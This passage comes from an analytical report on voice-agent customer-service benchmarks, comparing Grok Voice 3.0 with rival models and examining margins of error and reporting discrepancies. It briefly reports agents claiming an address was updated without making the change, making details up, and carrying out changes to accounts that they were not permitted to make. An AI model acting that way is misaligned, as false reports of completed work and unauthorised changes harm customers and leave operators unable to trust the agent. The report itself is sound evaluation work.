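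On this test, too, many models score near the maximum, with 14 of the 37 above 95%. Those 14 include GPT Realtime Mini, a small OpenAI model from October 2025, which scored 95.7% for timing but completed only 15.1% of τ-Voice's simulated service calls.

### What the timing scores leave out

Artificial Analysis' version omits two situations from the second academic benchmark, both common on support calls. In one, the user speaks to somebody else, such as a customer asking their partner to check the router. In the other, unrelated speech plays in the background, such as from a television. GPT-4o Realtime, which had been the best at interruptions, wrongly replied in 91% of the first cases and 93% of the second. A high Full Duplex Bench score therefore doesn't show whether Grok Voice 3.0 can ignore speech that isn't addressed to it.

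The benchmark's samples are also short and fixed. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes the first version as single-turn, mostly English and static. That version can't test what happens when an agent's badly timed remark confuses the caller, who then repeats half a sentence and confuses the agent.

*TurnBench* (2026) points out that benchmarks of this kind define a backchannel differently. A model that says "okay, sure" during a pause fails under the single-word rule of Lin, Lian and colleagues, but would pass on the DuplexAct benchmark, which allows up to three words.

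*TurnBench* also makes the state of the art look less impressive. The best of its 14 systems, which specialises in predicting who will speak next, detected 84.5% of turn endings and 94.5% of interruptions. These results can't be compared directly with those from Full Duplex Bench because the tasks differ too much. Still, the Candor clips were probably easier than ordinary conversation, since the researchers had removed overlapping speech and unclear cases.

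A more basic objection is that a given moment in a conversation doesn't have one right response. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, argue that the right timing depends on what the speaker wants. For example, "So I've been paying for nothing?" may be a question about the bill or a complaint that needs no immediate answer. Their benchmark, TACT, sorts 9,728 moments from conversations into six such intentions and compares the timing of a model's reply with the range of people's reply times in similar cases.

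People replied within a second to 78% of the remarks that called for an immediate answer, but to 7% of the rhetorical ones. The models replied quickly to nearly everything. The best of the 11 systems, GPT-Realtime-2, scored 0.47, compared with 0.86 for people. The 11 systems did not include Grok Voice. Moshi ranked second under fixed rules like those of the first Full-Duplex-Bench, but tenth by this measure.

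TACT's rankings also matched human judgments better than the fixed rules did, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.46, where 1 would mean the same order. This is good evidence that simple pass marks don't capture much of what people notice about timing. It is weaker evidence about support calls, because TACT's norms come mostly from ordinary conversations, and a support agent usually can't leave a bitter remark unanswered the way a friend can.

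*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of Grok Voice itself. It used 4,691 samples, some from customer service, to check both the model's timing and whether its next words made sense. It tested a version of Grok Voice older than 3.0, so the new model may do better.

The older Grok Voice stayed silent in 99.2% of the cases where it should have waited, but in about a quarter of those it then never replied or ignored what the speaker had gone on to say. GPT-Realtime-2.1 waited just as reliably and failed in one of these ways in only about 4%. On the dish call, an agent with this fault would wait for the second half of the serial number and then fail to use it, and Full Duplex Bench would still count the pause as a pass. A single model, GPT-5.4, judged the follow-up, so those percentages are less certain than the timing results.

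Grok Voice took its turn on time in only 30.3% of cases on DuplexAct, well below its Full Duplex Bench scores, probably mainly because DuplexAct sets a stricter deadline. In two of the three turn-taking conditions, it requires a reply no later than half a second after the speaker finishes, so a caller would hardly notice many of the failures. None of the four commercial models scored above 41.3% overall.

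Grok Voice's handling of interruptions is more of a concern. It always stopped when the user cut in, but took about 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.6 for GPT-Realtime-2.1. DuplexAct counts all of these stops as successes because it sets no deadline, even though the caller has to talk over the agent until it stops.

Models also had trouble adjusting an answer while still speaking. When a listener's remark called for a shorter version, the models that kept talking shortened their answers only 4.5% of the time on average. A customer who already knows how to restart a dish would probably have to interrupt outright to skip the instructions.

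DuplexAct also includes moments when the model should interrupt the user to help or to prevent harm. Grok Voice never interrupted in these cases, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 did so in 8.8% of them. If a customer said they were about to climb onto a wet roof to reach the dish, the older Grok Voice would probably have let them finish the sentence before warning them.

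## Simulated customer service calls: τ-Voice and EVA-Bench

τ-Voice and EVA-Bench use a second AI system to play the customer instead of fixed recordings. The simulated customer speaks aloud, reacts to the agent and sometimes talks over it. The agent has to solve the customer's problem through tool calls, and software then checks whether the right records changed. Only τ-Voice counts towards the index.

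### How a τ-Voice call works

Sierra, which sells AI customer service agents, published τ-Voice in March 2026. τ-Voice reuses the 278 tasks from Sierra's earlier test of text-based agents. The agent works for an airline in 50 tasks, a retailer in 114 and a telecoms company in 114. Airline customers want to change flights or upgrade seats, retail customers want to return or exchange items, and telecoms customers have trouble with bills and plans.

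As *τ-Voice* describes it, each call runs like this:

1. The tested model receives the company's policy document and a set of tools that read and change its database. Its instructions tell it to have customers spell names and email addresses letter by letter.
2. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI text model, plays the customer. It knows what the customer wants and writes each line as people speak, with "um" and "uh".
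3. ElevenLabs' software reads the line in a synthetic voice. Other software adds traffic or chatter, an occasional cough or dog bark, and the compression of a phone line, and it drops about 2% of the audio.
4. The two sides exchange audio in slices of a fifth of a second, so both can speak at once. Every two seconds, a language model decides whether the customer should interrupt or murmur "mm-hmm".
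5. After the call, software compares the database with the correct final state. A language model also checks whether the agent told the customer anything the task required.

The database check gives no partial credit. An agent fails if it promises a refund but never issues it, if it issues the refund but also cancels the wrong order, or if it completes only one of two requests.

Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, with seven synthetic callers. Two speak standard English, one calm and one impatient. The other five include a woman in her early eighties who needs help with technology and a hurried Senegalese man with a strong French accent.

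The simulated customer reads a transcript of the agent's speech instead of listening to the audio. If the agent garbled a confirmation number aloud, the customer would still receive it correctly. Sierra's reviewers could understand the agent in all 91 calls they checked, so this probably affects few results.

### A jigsaw exchange, moment by moment

One retail call in Sierra's paper lasts about three minutes. The customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. There is street noise on the line, and the agent is an older Gemini Live model from Google.

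| Time | What the customer does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Starts to explain that there are two problems | Breaks in with "Hello!" |
| 68 seconds | Cuts in to say "Jigsaw first" | Stops, then says nothing for five seconds |
| 82 seconds | Tells somebody else, "Give me a moment" | Stops confirming the exchange and answers, "Sure, take your time" |
| 113 seconds | Confirms the order while the agent is talking | Talks on |
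| 121 seconds | Says "mm-hmm" | Carries on, correctly |

None of these slips alone would make the agent fail. To pass, it has to exchange the right puzzle and record the right address, which it could do even after a clumsy conversation. Sierra measures the timing separately, and the τ-Voice scores that Artificial Analysis publishes count only whether the agent completed the task.

Timing and noise can still make a task fail indirectly. Sierra gives the example of a customer who says "yes" to a cancellation but can't be heard over background noise, so the agent keeps asking. In another, the agent mishears one letter of a confirmation code and can't verify the caller's identity, which the rest of the request depends on.

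### The gap between talking and typing

Because the tasks, tools and policies are the same as in Sierra's written test, comparing the scores shows how much ability a model loses by having to talk. In the first results, GPT-5, reasoning and answering in text, completed 85% of the tasks. The best of three voice models completed 51% when the callers had American accents and there was no noise or interruption, and 38% under realistic conditions.

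That best model was xAI's, from December 2025. On clean calls, it nearly matched GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering and completed 54% of the tasks. Bad phone lines explain only part of the gap, since most of it was already there on clean calls. xAI's next model, which added reasoning in the background, scored much higher.

The averages don't show how much results varied by type of task. On clean calls, OpenAI's model completed 71% of the retail tasks and xAI's completed 48%. On the telecoms tasks, OpenAI's completed only 28% and xAI's completed 58%, so a retailer and a phone company could reasonably have chosen different suppliers.

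xAI's model also had trouble with accents. When Sierra changed only the callers' voices, its score on the retail tasks fell from 48% to 30%, while Google's fell from 45% to 44%. It interrupted customers a lot, too, at a rate of 84 times per 100 turns compared with 14 for OpenAI's model. These are results for a model three releases older than Grok Voice 3.0, but they show what xAI had to fix.

Two reviewers then identified the first serious mistake in each of 91 failed calls. The agent made that mistake in 77 of them. In 29 of those it reasoned badly, in 26 it misheard something, and in 12 it made something up. One agent told a customer, "I've updated your shipping address," without making any tool call. Names and email addresses were the most common obstacle, even when customers spelled them out.

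In the other 14 calls, the simulated customer made the first mistake, for example by handling its own request illogically. Every model therefore fails some τ-Voice calls because of flaws in the benchmark, and a perfect score may be impossible.

### The current scores and their margin of error

In mid-November, the leaderboard from Artificial Analysis listed these τ-Voice scores:

| Model | Score | Trials |
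|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1 (High) | 79.9% | 3 |
| GPT-Live-1 (with GPT-6 Astra) | 74.5% | 1 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 68.6% | 3 |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 56.5% | 3 |
| Grok Voice 1.0 | 52.1% | 3 |

A trial is one run through all 278 tasks. A model's results vary between runs, and a different set of tasks would have been slightly easier or harder, so each score has a margin of error. For a pass rate *p* over *n* calls, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that.

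For GPT-Live-1, *p* is 0.745 and *n* is 278, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points and a margin of 5.1. Its true pass rate is plausibly between about 69% and 80%, a range that includes Grok Voice 3.0's score.

Grok's score is uncertain as well. Its margin of error would be 3.1 points if the 834 calls in its three trials were independent. They aren't fully independent because each trial repeats the same tasks, so the real margin is between 3.1 and 5.3 points. Even at 3.1, the margin of error on the difference between the two models is about 6 points, which is larger than GPT-Live-1's lead of 2.9 points, or about eight calls in a run of 278.

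So the evidence doesn't establish which of the two is better at these calls. Both models faced the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this calculation suggests, but the margin of error would have to shrink by more than half for the lead to be meaningful. According to 杨, SpaceXSI's launch announcement called the two scores comparable, which is fair.

Grok's 3.0-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking is also within the margin, so the same caution applies. Phonic 1's 8.3-point lead over Grok is more solid, because the margin would be about 7 points even if each model's three trials carried no more information than one.

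Grok Voice 3.0 scored 15.1 points higher than version 2.0, a gain far too large to be due to chance. Version 2.0 scored only 4.4 points higher than version 1.0, which is about the margin of error, so most of the progress this test can confirm came with the October release of version 3.0.

### Why Grok Voice 1.0 has two scores

When xAI launched Grok Voice 1.0 in April under its original name, it announced that the model had taken first place on Sierra's τ-Voice leaderboard. The news site Claw Times reported the score as 67.3%, and Sierra's own post about *τ-Voice* gives it as 67%. A few weeks later, the same model also came first in Artificial Analysis's first published τ-Voice results, but with a score of 52.1%, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*.

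Different averaging can't explain the 15.2-point gap. The launch scores were 62.3% for retail, 66% for airline and 73.7% for telecoms, which average 67.3%, or 67.6% when weighted by the number of tasks. The gap is also too large to be chance, since a single trial at that level has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The two tests must have differed in some way that affected the scores.

The callers' voices are one known difference. Sierra keeps its official voices private so companies can't tune their models to them, but publishes a script that generates equivalent ones. Artificial Analysis made its own voices from prompts adapted from Sierra's public code. Both organizations used GPT-4.1 to write the customer's lines and ElevenLabs to speak them.

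The gap also varies from model to model:

| Model | Score reported at xAI's launch | Score from Artificial Analysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 1.0 | 67.3% | 52.1% | −15.2 |
| Grok Voice Fast 1.0 | 38.3% | 27.4% | −10.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 43.8% | 37.7% (High setting) | −6.1 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 35.3% | 38.8% | +3.5 |

xAI's two models lost the most. That fits an explanation based on voices, because accents had hurt xAI's December model far more than its competitors. (The December model scored 38% in Sierra's paper, incidentally, which supports the guess that it was Grok Voice Fast 1.0.) But it is only a plausible explanation. Differences in the agent's instructions, the connection settings or the version of the model could also have contributed, and neither Sierra nor Artificial Analysis discusses the discrepancy in its description of the test.

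For comparisons with newer models, 52.1% is the better figure because Artificial Analysis tested the whole series. On its test, Grok Voice improved by 19.5 points in six months, reaching 71.6% with version 3.0. Measured from the launch figure of 67.3%, the improvement would appear to be only about 4 points.

The discrepancy also suggests that any single τ-Voice score is less certain than its calculated margin implies. The margin covers chance and the choice of tasks but not the choice of voices, which may have moved one model's result by three times the margin.

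### τ-Voice 2.0

Artificial Analysis has since adopted τ-Voice 2.0, which has 150 tasks in English, 50 for each of the three businesses. GPT-5.5 now plays the customer, in one of two synthetic voices. Every model gets three trials, and a call can last up to 40 minutes. If the simulated customer contradicts its instructions, Artificial Analysis discards the call and reruns it, up to three times, which should remove many of the failures the customer caused.

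Scores on the two versions aren't comparable. The tasks, the simulated customer and the voices have all changed, and the airline category now counts as much as retail and telecoms.

In version 2.0, GPT-Live-1's voice model receives the instructions all models share, plus instructions to pass reasoning and tool calls to the second model behind it. The software also generates the caller's side in real time for GPT-Live-1 only. These are Sierra's default settings for the product, and there is a case for testing an unusual design the way its users would run it. But the other models don't get instructions written for their designs, so a narrow win for GPT-Live-1 would be hard to interpret.

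The scores in the tables above come from version 1.0, although the leaderboard's labels could suggest otherwise. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis labelled the charts "τ-Voice" and noted that GPT-Live-1's result came from one trial. About a week later, it had relabelled them "τ-Voice 2.0" and described the results as averages of three trials, but its summary table still listed 71.6% for Grok Voice 3.0 and 74.5% for GPT-Live-1. Version 2.0 has new tasks and a new caller, so it is very unlikely to have produced identical results for every model.

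The 74.5% score cannot be a version 2.0 result. Version 2.0 scores are the number of passes out of 450, and 335 passes would give 74.4% while 336 would give 74.7%. Phonic 1's 79.9% and Gemini's 68.6% are also impossible on version 2.0.

Artificial Analysis also describes two newer tests in the same family. In one of them, τ-Banking, the agent works for a fictional bank and has to find the relevant policy among 698 documents before it acts. The test has 97 tasks, each run once, so its scores will have a margin of error of up to 10 points.

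τ-Entity is closer to the problem of the misheard account number. The agent phones a customer of a clinic, garage or hotel to collect one missing detail, such as a name, a code or a medication. It has 200 tasks, and a task counts only if the agent records the exact value in ordinary audio, over a very noisy line and with heavily distorted speech. A model that got each of these right 90% of the time would pass only about 73% of the tasks if its errors were independent. The November leaderboard tables have no scores for Grok Voice 3.0, or any other model, on either test.

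### EVA-Bench

τ-Voice passes a call if the database is correct at the end and the agent has communicated whatever the task required. A call can meet both conditions even if the agent quoted a wrong fee, misread a digit of a confirmation code, or paused for six seconds before every answer. ServiceNow designed EVA-Bench to catch such problems.

EVA-Bench has 213 scenarios set in an airline's customer service, a healthcare employer's HR department and a company's IT helpdesk. They focus on problems people tend to phone about, such as rebooking a flight, and include names and codes that are easy to mishear. As on τ-Voice, an AI system speaks as the customer. It follows a decision tree that specifies what the customer would accept, so every agent faces the same demands.

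ServiceNow also checks the simulated customer, which the first version of τ-Voice did not do during its runs. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of calls in a sample from four systems had to be rerun, almost always because the simulated customer had strayed from its instructions. Seven people listened to 50 finished airline calls and judged all of them realistic.

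Each call gets separate verdicts for accuracy and for experience, and has to meet three requirements to pass either one:

| Verdict | Requirement | A call that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The database ends up exactly right | The agent rebooks the wrong flight |
| Accuracy | The agent keeps to the policy and the facts | The agent misstates a fee |
| Accuracy | The agent says important details correctly | The agent reads out "B" for "D" in a code |
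| Experience | The agent speaks at the right time | The agent leaves long silences |
| Experience | The conversation moves forward | The agent asks the same question twice |
| Experience | The answers are short enough to follow by ear | The agent lists nine flights in one breath |

Software checks the database and the timing. AI models judge the other four requirements, and they agreed with human linguists about as well as the linguists agreed with each other.

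Requiring all three makes the accuracy score much stricter than task completion alone. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the database right in 73.9% of calls, but only 46.7% of its calls passed for accuracy. It failed mostly on policy and facts. An agent like that would look much better under scoring like τ-Voice's than it would to a customer who had been told the wrong fee.

None of the 12 systems in the paper passed at least half its calls for both accuracy and experience. The most accurate, a cascaded system built around GPT-5.4, passed 50.4% of its calls for accuracy but fewer than 1% for experience, because it took more than five seconds to answer when it used a tool. GPT-Realtime-1.5 had the best balance, with 46.7% for accuracy and 57% for experience.

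Together, accents and café noise lowered the cascaded systems' task completion by an average of 19 points, while the speech-to-speech models lost no more than 5 on average. This is some of the better evidence for the single-model design, although it covers only three speech-to-speech models and one accent, French. Unlike EVA-Bench, τ-Voice changes the caller's personality along with the accent, so part of the apparent effect of accents on xAI's model may have come from callers who were more hurried or distracted.

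### Grok Voice 3.0's score of 74%

Grok Voice 3.0 scored 74% for accuracy on EVA-Bench, and no model beat it on accuracy and experience combined, Riley reported at the launch. Riley gives no scores for its rivals. The closest available comparison is with the systems in ServiceNow's paper:

| System | Design | Accuracy | Date published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 3.0 | Speech-to-speech | 74% | October 2026 |
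| Nova-3, GPT-5.4 and Sonic 3 | Cascaded | 50.4% | May 2026 |
| Scribe, Gemini 3 Flash and ElevenLabs' voice | Cascaded | 49.0% | May 2026 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Speech-to-speech | 46.7% | May 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Speech-to-speech | 29.2% | May 2026 |

The 24-point lead is less impressive because the paper tests older systems. It doesn't cover GPT-Live-1, Gemini 3.8 Live or Phonic 1, the models a buyer would compare with Grok Voice today.

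The comparison also assumes that the 74% is the strict accuracy score. If it were only the share of calls that left the database in the correct state, Grok Voice 3.0 would match GPT-Realtime-1.5's 73.9%. The strict reading is more likely because SpaceXSI pairs the figure with a claim about both accuracy and experience, the benchmark's two main scores.

It isn't clear who ran the test. EVA-Bench is open source, so SpaceXSI could have run it. Riley quotes Nitin Aggarwal, a product director at ServiceNow, praising the model's accuracy and natural conversation, which suggests that ServiceNow at least accepted the result. Until ServiceNow publishes the 74% score alongside scores for other current models, it is best treated as a figure from SpaceXSI.

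The EVA-Bench calls also probably had no added noise or accents. Riley mentions more than 200 scenarios, and Bogavelli and colleagues used all 213 only for calls without noise or accents, testing the harder conditions on 90 of them. In that respect, the 71.6% on τ-Voice was harder to achieve.

Grok's scores on both benchmarks are for English. In December, ServiceNow extended its benchmark to other languages in Bogavelli (2026), *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual*. Six voice systems were on average 17 points less accurate across nine other languages than in English, according to *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), a summary in the French publication Le Fil IA. They lost 6 points in German, 26 in Korean and 35 in Japanese. With the average loss, a model that scored 74% in English would score 57%, which matters because SpaceXSI promotes Grok Voice for support in several languages.

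### What it would mean to fail a quarter of calls

If a company received 1,000 calls a day as hard as those in τ-Voice, Grok Voice 3.0 would leave the customer's records wrong or unchanged in about 280 of them. The amount of harm would depend on how those calls failed.

τ-Voice counts failures the same even when their consequences differ, so two models with equal scores could differ greatly in how much damage they do. If the agent can't verify a caller's name and passes the call to a person, the customer loses a few minutes and the company pays for some staff time. If the agent says it has corrected an address but hasn't, the customer finds out when the parcel doesn't arrive. A credit to the wrong account costs money and may never be noticed.

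An agent that can handle 72% of the calls is still useful if it fails openly, because people can take the rest. If it fails silently, somebody has to check the successful calls as well, which takes away much of the saving.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found that automatic checking of transcripts works badly. Im ran 2,160 conversations with text agents on Sierra's airline and retail tasks and used a language model to judge the transcripts. The judge almost always gave the same verdict when it judged a transcript again, but it agreed with the database check only 56.2% of the time. In 11 of the conversations, the agent made a change that it wasn't allowed to make, and the judge passed at least 10 of them. A business has no answer key to compare its database with, so it could easily rely on a judge like this and believe that its agent was doing fine.

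Companies may also struggle to predict which calls an agent will fail, and so which ones to send to people from the start. Bogavelli and colleagues ran each EVA-Bench scenario five times and found that an agent's results varied more between attempts at the same scenario than between scenarios. GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed for accuracy at least once in 71% of the scenarios, but its chance of passing all five attempts averaged only 28%. Grok Voice 3.0 may be more consistent, but its 74% score doesn't show whether it is.

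The real failure rate may be lower, because both benchmarks favour difficult calls. Many shoppers in τ-Voice have several requests or change their minds halfway through, while real support lines also get many simple questions, such as about opening hours. But real customers forget things and are less patient than Sierra's simulated ones, and real account systems don't respond instantly, which could raise the rate. A company can only find its own failure rate by testing the agent on its own calls.

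Checking actions instead of conversations can also limit the damage. In Im's experiment, a simple rule that compared whether a change was expected with whether one had happened caught all 11 forbidden changes without using a language model. More elaborate checks before each change did not significantly reduce the number of forbidden changes. They also rejected valid requests, because they worked from a summary that left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity.

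## Blind calls with people: preference and task success

The remaining two components of the index come from calls with people. In the Speech Agent Arena, which Artificial Analysis opened on 24 August 2026, people complete the same scenario with two unidentified voice systems and choose the one they prefer. Their votes determine each system's Preference Elo. Some scenarios require an action, such as making a booking. For these, Artificial Analysis also checks how often each system takes the right action, which is its Task Success Rate. In November, Grok Voice 3.0 had the highest Task Success Rate of any speech-to-speech model but the fourth-highest Preference Elo.

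### One round: a dental booking

The callers are paid, screened participants from outside the company, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026). Each round uses one of 35 scenarios. In 15, the agent needs tools, for example to order two different pizzas and a side for less than $45 including delivery. In the other 20, the agent only answers questions using information in its instructions, such as a swimming pool's Sunday hours and prices.

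Artificial Analysis has published one scenario, a new patient's first dental check-up, and keeps the rest private. As Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* sets it out, the participant plays Joanne Mitchell and receives a date of birth, a phone number, a member number and four instructions:

1. Give the member number so that the receptionist can find the registration.
2. Ask for Tuesday at 9:30am.
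3. If that time isn't free, book the earliest available morning.
4. Have the receptionist read the booked day and time back.

The agent plays Alex, the receptionist at Brightwater Dental. Its instructions are to confirm a new patient's registration before booking, keep its replies short, look up any fact that a tool can provide, and hang up only when the caller is clearly done. It has six tools, one each for finding the patient's record, listing free times, making the booking, saving the caller's details, referring a request to a supervisor and ending the call.

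Each participant makes the same call to both systems and then has to pick one, because the Arena doesn't allow ties. Participants also answer more detailed questions and report any trouble with listening or language, but these answers don't count towards the rating.

### How votes become a rating

Artificial Analysis converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from one-against-one contests. The model assigns each system a single strength and assumes that the odds of A beating B equal A's strength divided by B's. On the Elo scale, which is best known from chess, the probability that a participant prefers A to B is

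P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Software finds the ratings under which the actual votes would have been most likely.

This method can compare systems that never faced each other. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If they also prefer B to C 60% of the time, the predicted odds for A against C are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is 69%. The prediction relies on each system having a single overall strength. It would fail if people preferred A for bookings and C for casual questions, so Artificial Analysis also calculates separate ratings for scenarios with and without tools.

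The predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change them. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 1000.

On launch day, SpaceXSI listed Grok Voice 3.0 at 1070 and GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra at 1048. The gap is 22 points, so the formula gives

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.881) ≈ 0.53

Out of 100 people who called both, about 53 would prefer Grok Voice and 47 would prefer GPT-Live-1. A 100-point rating gap would make the split 64 to 36, and a 400-point gap would make it 91 to 9. The gaps between the leading models are small in practice, and most buyers would struggle to notice a 53% preference in their own trials.

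### How far to trust a gap

A 22-point gap is also small compared with the margin of error. A version of Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* from before Grok Voice 3.0 lists 650 to 820 calls for most models, with 95% margins of ±27 to ±30 points. If two models each have a margin of 28 points and their errors are independent, the margin on the gap between them is about 40 points.

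By November, Grok Voice 3.0's lead over GPT-Live-1 had grown to 32 points, 1059 to 1027. That is still within 40 points, so the votes don't establish which of the two people prefer. Its 93-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking is much more reliable and corresponds to people preferring Grok 63% of the time.

New models can have wider margins. Artificial Analysis publishes a rating once a model has made at least 100 calls and its margin is no more than 75 points. With a margin that wide, a 22-point lead could easily become a deficit as more votes came in.

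Ratings have also changed by more than their margins. Grok Voice 2.0 was rated 908 in August, with a range of 880 to 936, and 991 in November. Its Task Success Rate hardly changed, from 94.7% to 94.6%, so a sudden improvement in the model is unlikely to explain the rise.

Part of the cause is probably the scale's fixed point. All 16 other speech-to-speech models on both the August and November lists gained points, typically about 40. Because GPT-Realtime-1.5 is fixed at 1000, the other models' ratings rise when it starts to lose more often. But Grok Voice 2.0 gained about twice the typical amount, so new votes or new opponents must have helped it in particular.

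Ratings from different months are therefore a poor basis for comparison. In November, Grok Voice 3.0 had a rating of 1059, 30 points behind the 1089 of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal, a Google model at its lowest reasoning setting. Using the Google model's August rating of 1046 instead would wrongly put Grok Voice 3.0 13 points ahead.

On the November list, Grok Voice 3.0 is 68 points above version 2.0 and 156 above version 1.0. The formula predicts that people would prefer it to version 2.0 about 60% of the time and to version 1.0 about 71% of the time. Both gaps are well outside the usual margin, so SpaceXSI very probably made the model more pleasant to talk to.

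### Checking that the agent did the task

Participants can say which call went better, but they can't see whether the task was completed, such as whether the dental clinic's system contains a booking. For the 15 scenarios with tools, Artificial Analysis has language models check this afterwards in two steps.

The first judge reads the transcript and decides whether the call is a fair test. It removes calls in which the participant abandoned the task, changed it in a way the scenario doesn't allow, or never asked for the action, and calls whose transcript is too damaged to assess. It keeps calls with small departures, such as a participant forgetting to ask for the time to be read back, or changing their mind but staying within the scenario's limits.

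The second judge receives the transcript and a complete record of the agent's tool calls, including the results. It checks that the agent made every required final call, such as the booking, with details that match what the caller last asked for. It also checks that the agent took no unrequested final actions.

Applied to the dental booking, these rules would produce verdicts like the following:

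| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Tuesday at 9:30 isn't free, and the agent books the earliest free morning | Success |
| The first booking attempt returns an error, and the second works | Success |
| The agent makes the right booking but never reads it back | Success |
| The agent tells the caller that the appointment is booked but makes no booking | Failure |
| The agent books an afternoon | Failure |
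| The agent books two appointments | Failure |
| The caller hangs up without asking for an appointment | Excluded |

The Task Success Rate is the number of successes divided by the number of successes and failures. Excluded calls count in neither.

The rules are strict about the final action but lenient about the steps before it. Brightwater Dental's policy requires the agent to confirm a new patient's registration first, but the second judge doesn't score supporting lookups, so an agent that skipped the check and booked the right time would apparently pass. At a real clinic, that might cause only some confusion at the front desk, but skipping an identity check at a bank would be a serious failure.

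The rules are also lenient about names. If a caller doesn't spell their surname, the judge accepts a plausible variant as long as the booking still works, so the Task Success Rate hardly tests whether an agent can take down an unusual name. Numbers, dates, times and anything the caller spelled out have to match exactly.

### The task success results and their uncertainty

Artificial Analysis listed these results in November:

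| Model | Task Success Rate | Failures per 1,000 eligible calls |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 94.8% | 52 |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 94.6% | 54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 93.2% | 68 |
| Phonic 1 (High) | 92.3% | 77 |
| GPT-Live-1 (with Sol) | 90.9% | 91 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 89.1% | 109 |
| GPT-Live-1 (with GPT-6 Astra) | 87.4% | 126 |
| Grok Voice 1.0 | 80.7% | 193 |

Each rate depends on a limited number of calls, and Artificial Analysis expresses the uncertainty as a Wilson score interval. The simpler margin of error, which adds and subtracts the same amount, works badly near 100% because the upper end can go past it. The Wilson interval avoids this by reaching further towards the middle of the scale. For a success rate *p* over *n* calls, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

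(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√((*p*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4*n*)/*n*)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Suppose that Grok Voice 3.0 had 250 eligible calls and succeeded in 237 of them, which is 94.8%. The number is hypothetical but realistic, because Grok Voice 2.0's published interval in August, 91.5% to 96.8%, matches about 285 eligible calls. The calculation goes as follows:

- The first part of the top line is 0.948 + 3.84/500 = 0.9557.
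- The part after the ± sign is 1.96 × √((0.0493 + 0.0038)/250) = 0.0286.
- The bottom line is 1 + 3.84/250 = 1.0154.
- The lower end is (0.9557 − 0.0286)/1.0154 = 0.913, and the upper end is (0.9557 + 0.0286)/1.0154 = 0.969.

So the true rate would plausibly lie between 91.3% and 96.9%. That range includes the rates for version 2.0, Gemini 3.8 Live and Phonic 1, and the Arena can't reliably rank these three and Grok Voice 3.0 on task success.

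SpaceXSI's claim of a record for resolving support calls is true on this measure, but the previous record holder was its own version 2.0. Version 3.0's 0.2-point lead is negligible, since it would amount to half a call out of 250. The improvement from version 1.0 to 2.0 was much larger, with the failure rate falling from about 19% to 5%.

The lead over GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra is more convincing. If each model had 250 eligible calls, the 7.4-point difference would have a margin of error of about 5 points. With only 100 calls each, the margin of error would be about 8 points, so chance could explain the difference.

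### Easier tasks than τ-Voice

Grok Voice 3.0 completed 94.8% of these tasks but only 71.6% of Sierra's simulated service calls. The gap is far wider for other models. The standard version of Gemini 3.8 Live completed 93.2% of the Arena's tasks and 30.1% of Sierra's, and GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 85.1% and 38.8%.

The dental booking suggests why, since it has one request, a short list of rules and one action that matters. Sierra's calls often combine several requests with a long policy document, noise and strong accents.

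GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra shows the opposite pattern to standard Gemini 3.8 Live. It narrowly beat Grok Voice 3.0 on Sierra's τ-Voice test but completed fewer tasks in the Arena than several models that scored much lower on τ-Voice. In the Arena it was even 3.5 points behind the same voice model with Sol, which scored 15 points lower on τ-Voice. That 3.5-point gap is small enough to be chance, but the result does suggest that a stronger reasoning model helps little with a simple booking.

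The Arena result is more relevant than τ-Voice for a business that mostly takes appointments, and the standard Gemini model looks like a strong candidate for that work. τ-Voice is closer to what an agent like Starlink's does, since that agent has to diagnose faults and decide on credits.

### Pleasant calls that fail

The most popular model in the Arena is one of the worst at completing tasks. These were the leading models by Preference Elo in November, with Grok Voice 2.0 for comparison:

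| Model | Preference Elo | Task Success Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal | 1089 | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1074 | 93.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live High | 1062 | 71.8% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 1059 | 94.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 (with Sol) | 1037 | 90.9% |
| GPT-Live-1 (with GPT-6 Astra) | 1027 | 87.4% |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 991 | 94.6% |

Three Google configurations rank above Grok Voice 3.0, but their leads are all within the usual margin of error. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal failed about a quarter of its tasks, nearly five times Grok Voice 3.0's failure rate.

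SpaceXSI's launch table shows Grok Voice 3.0 ahead on preference, but compares it only with version 2.0, GPT-Live-1 and the Extended Thinking version of Gemini 3.8 Live. It leaves out Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which led the Arena's first results in August and again in November.

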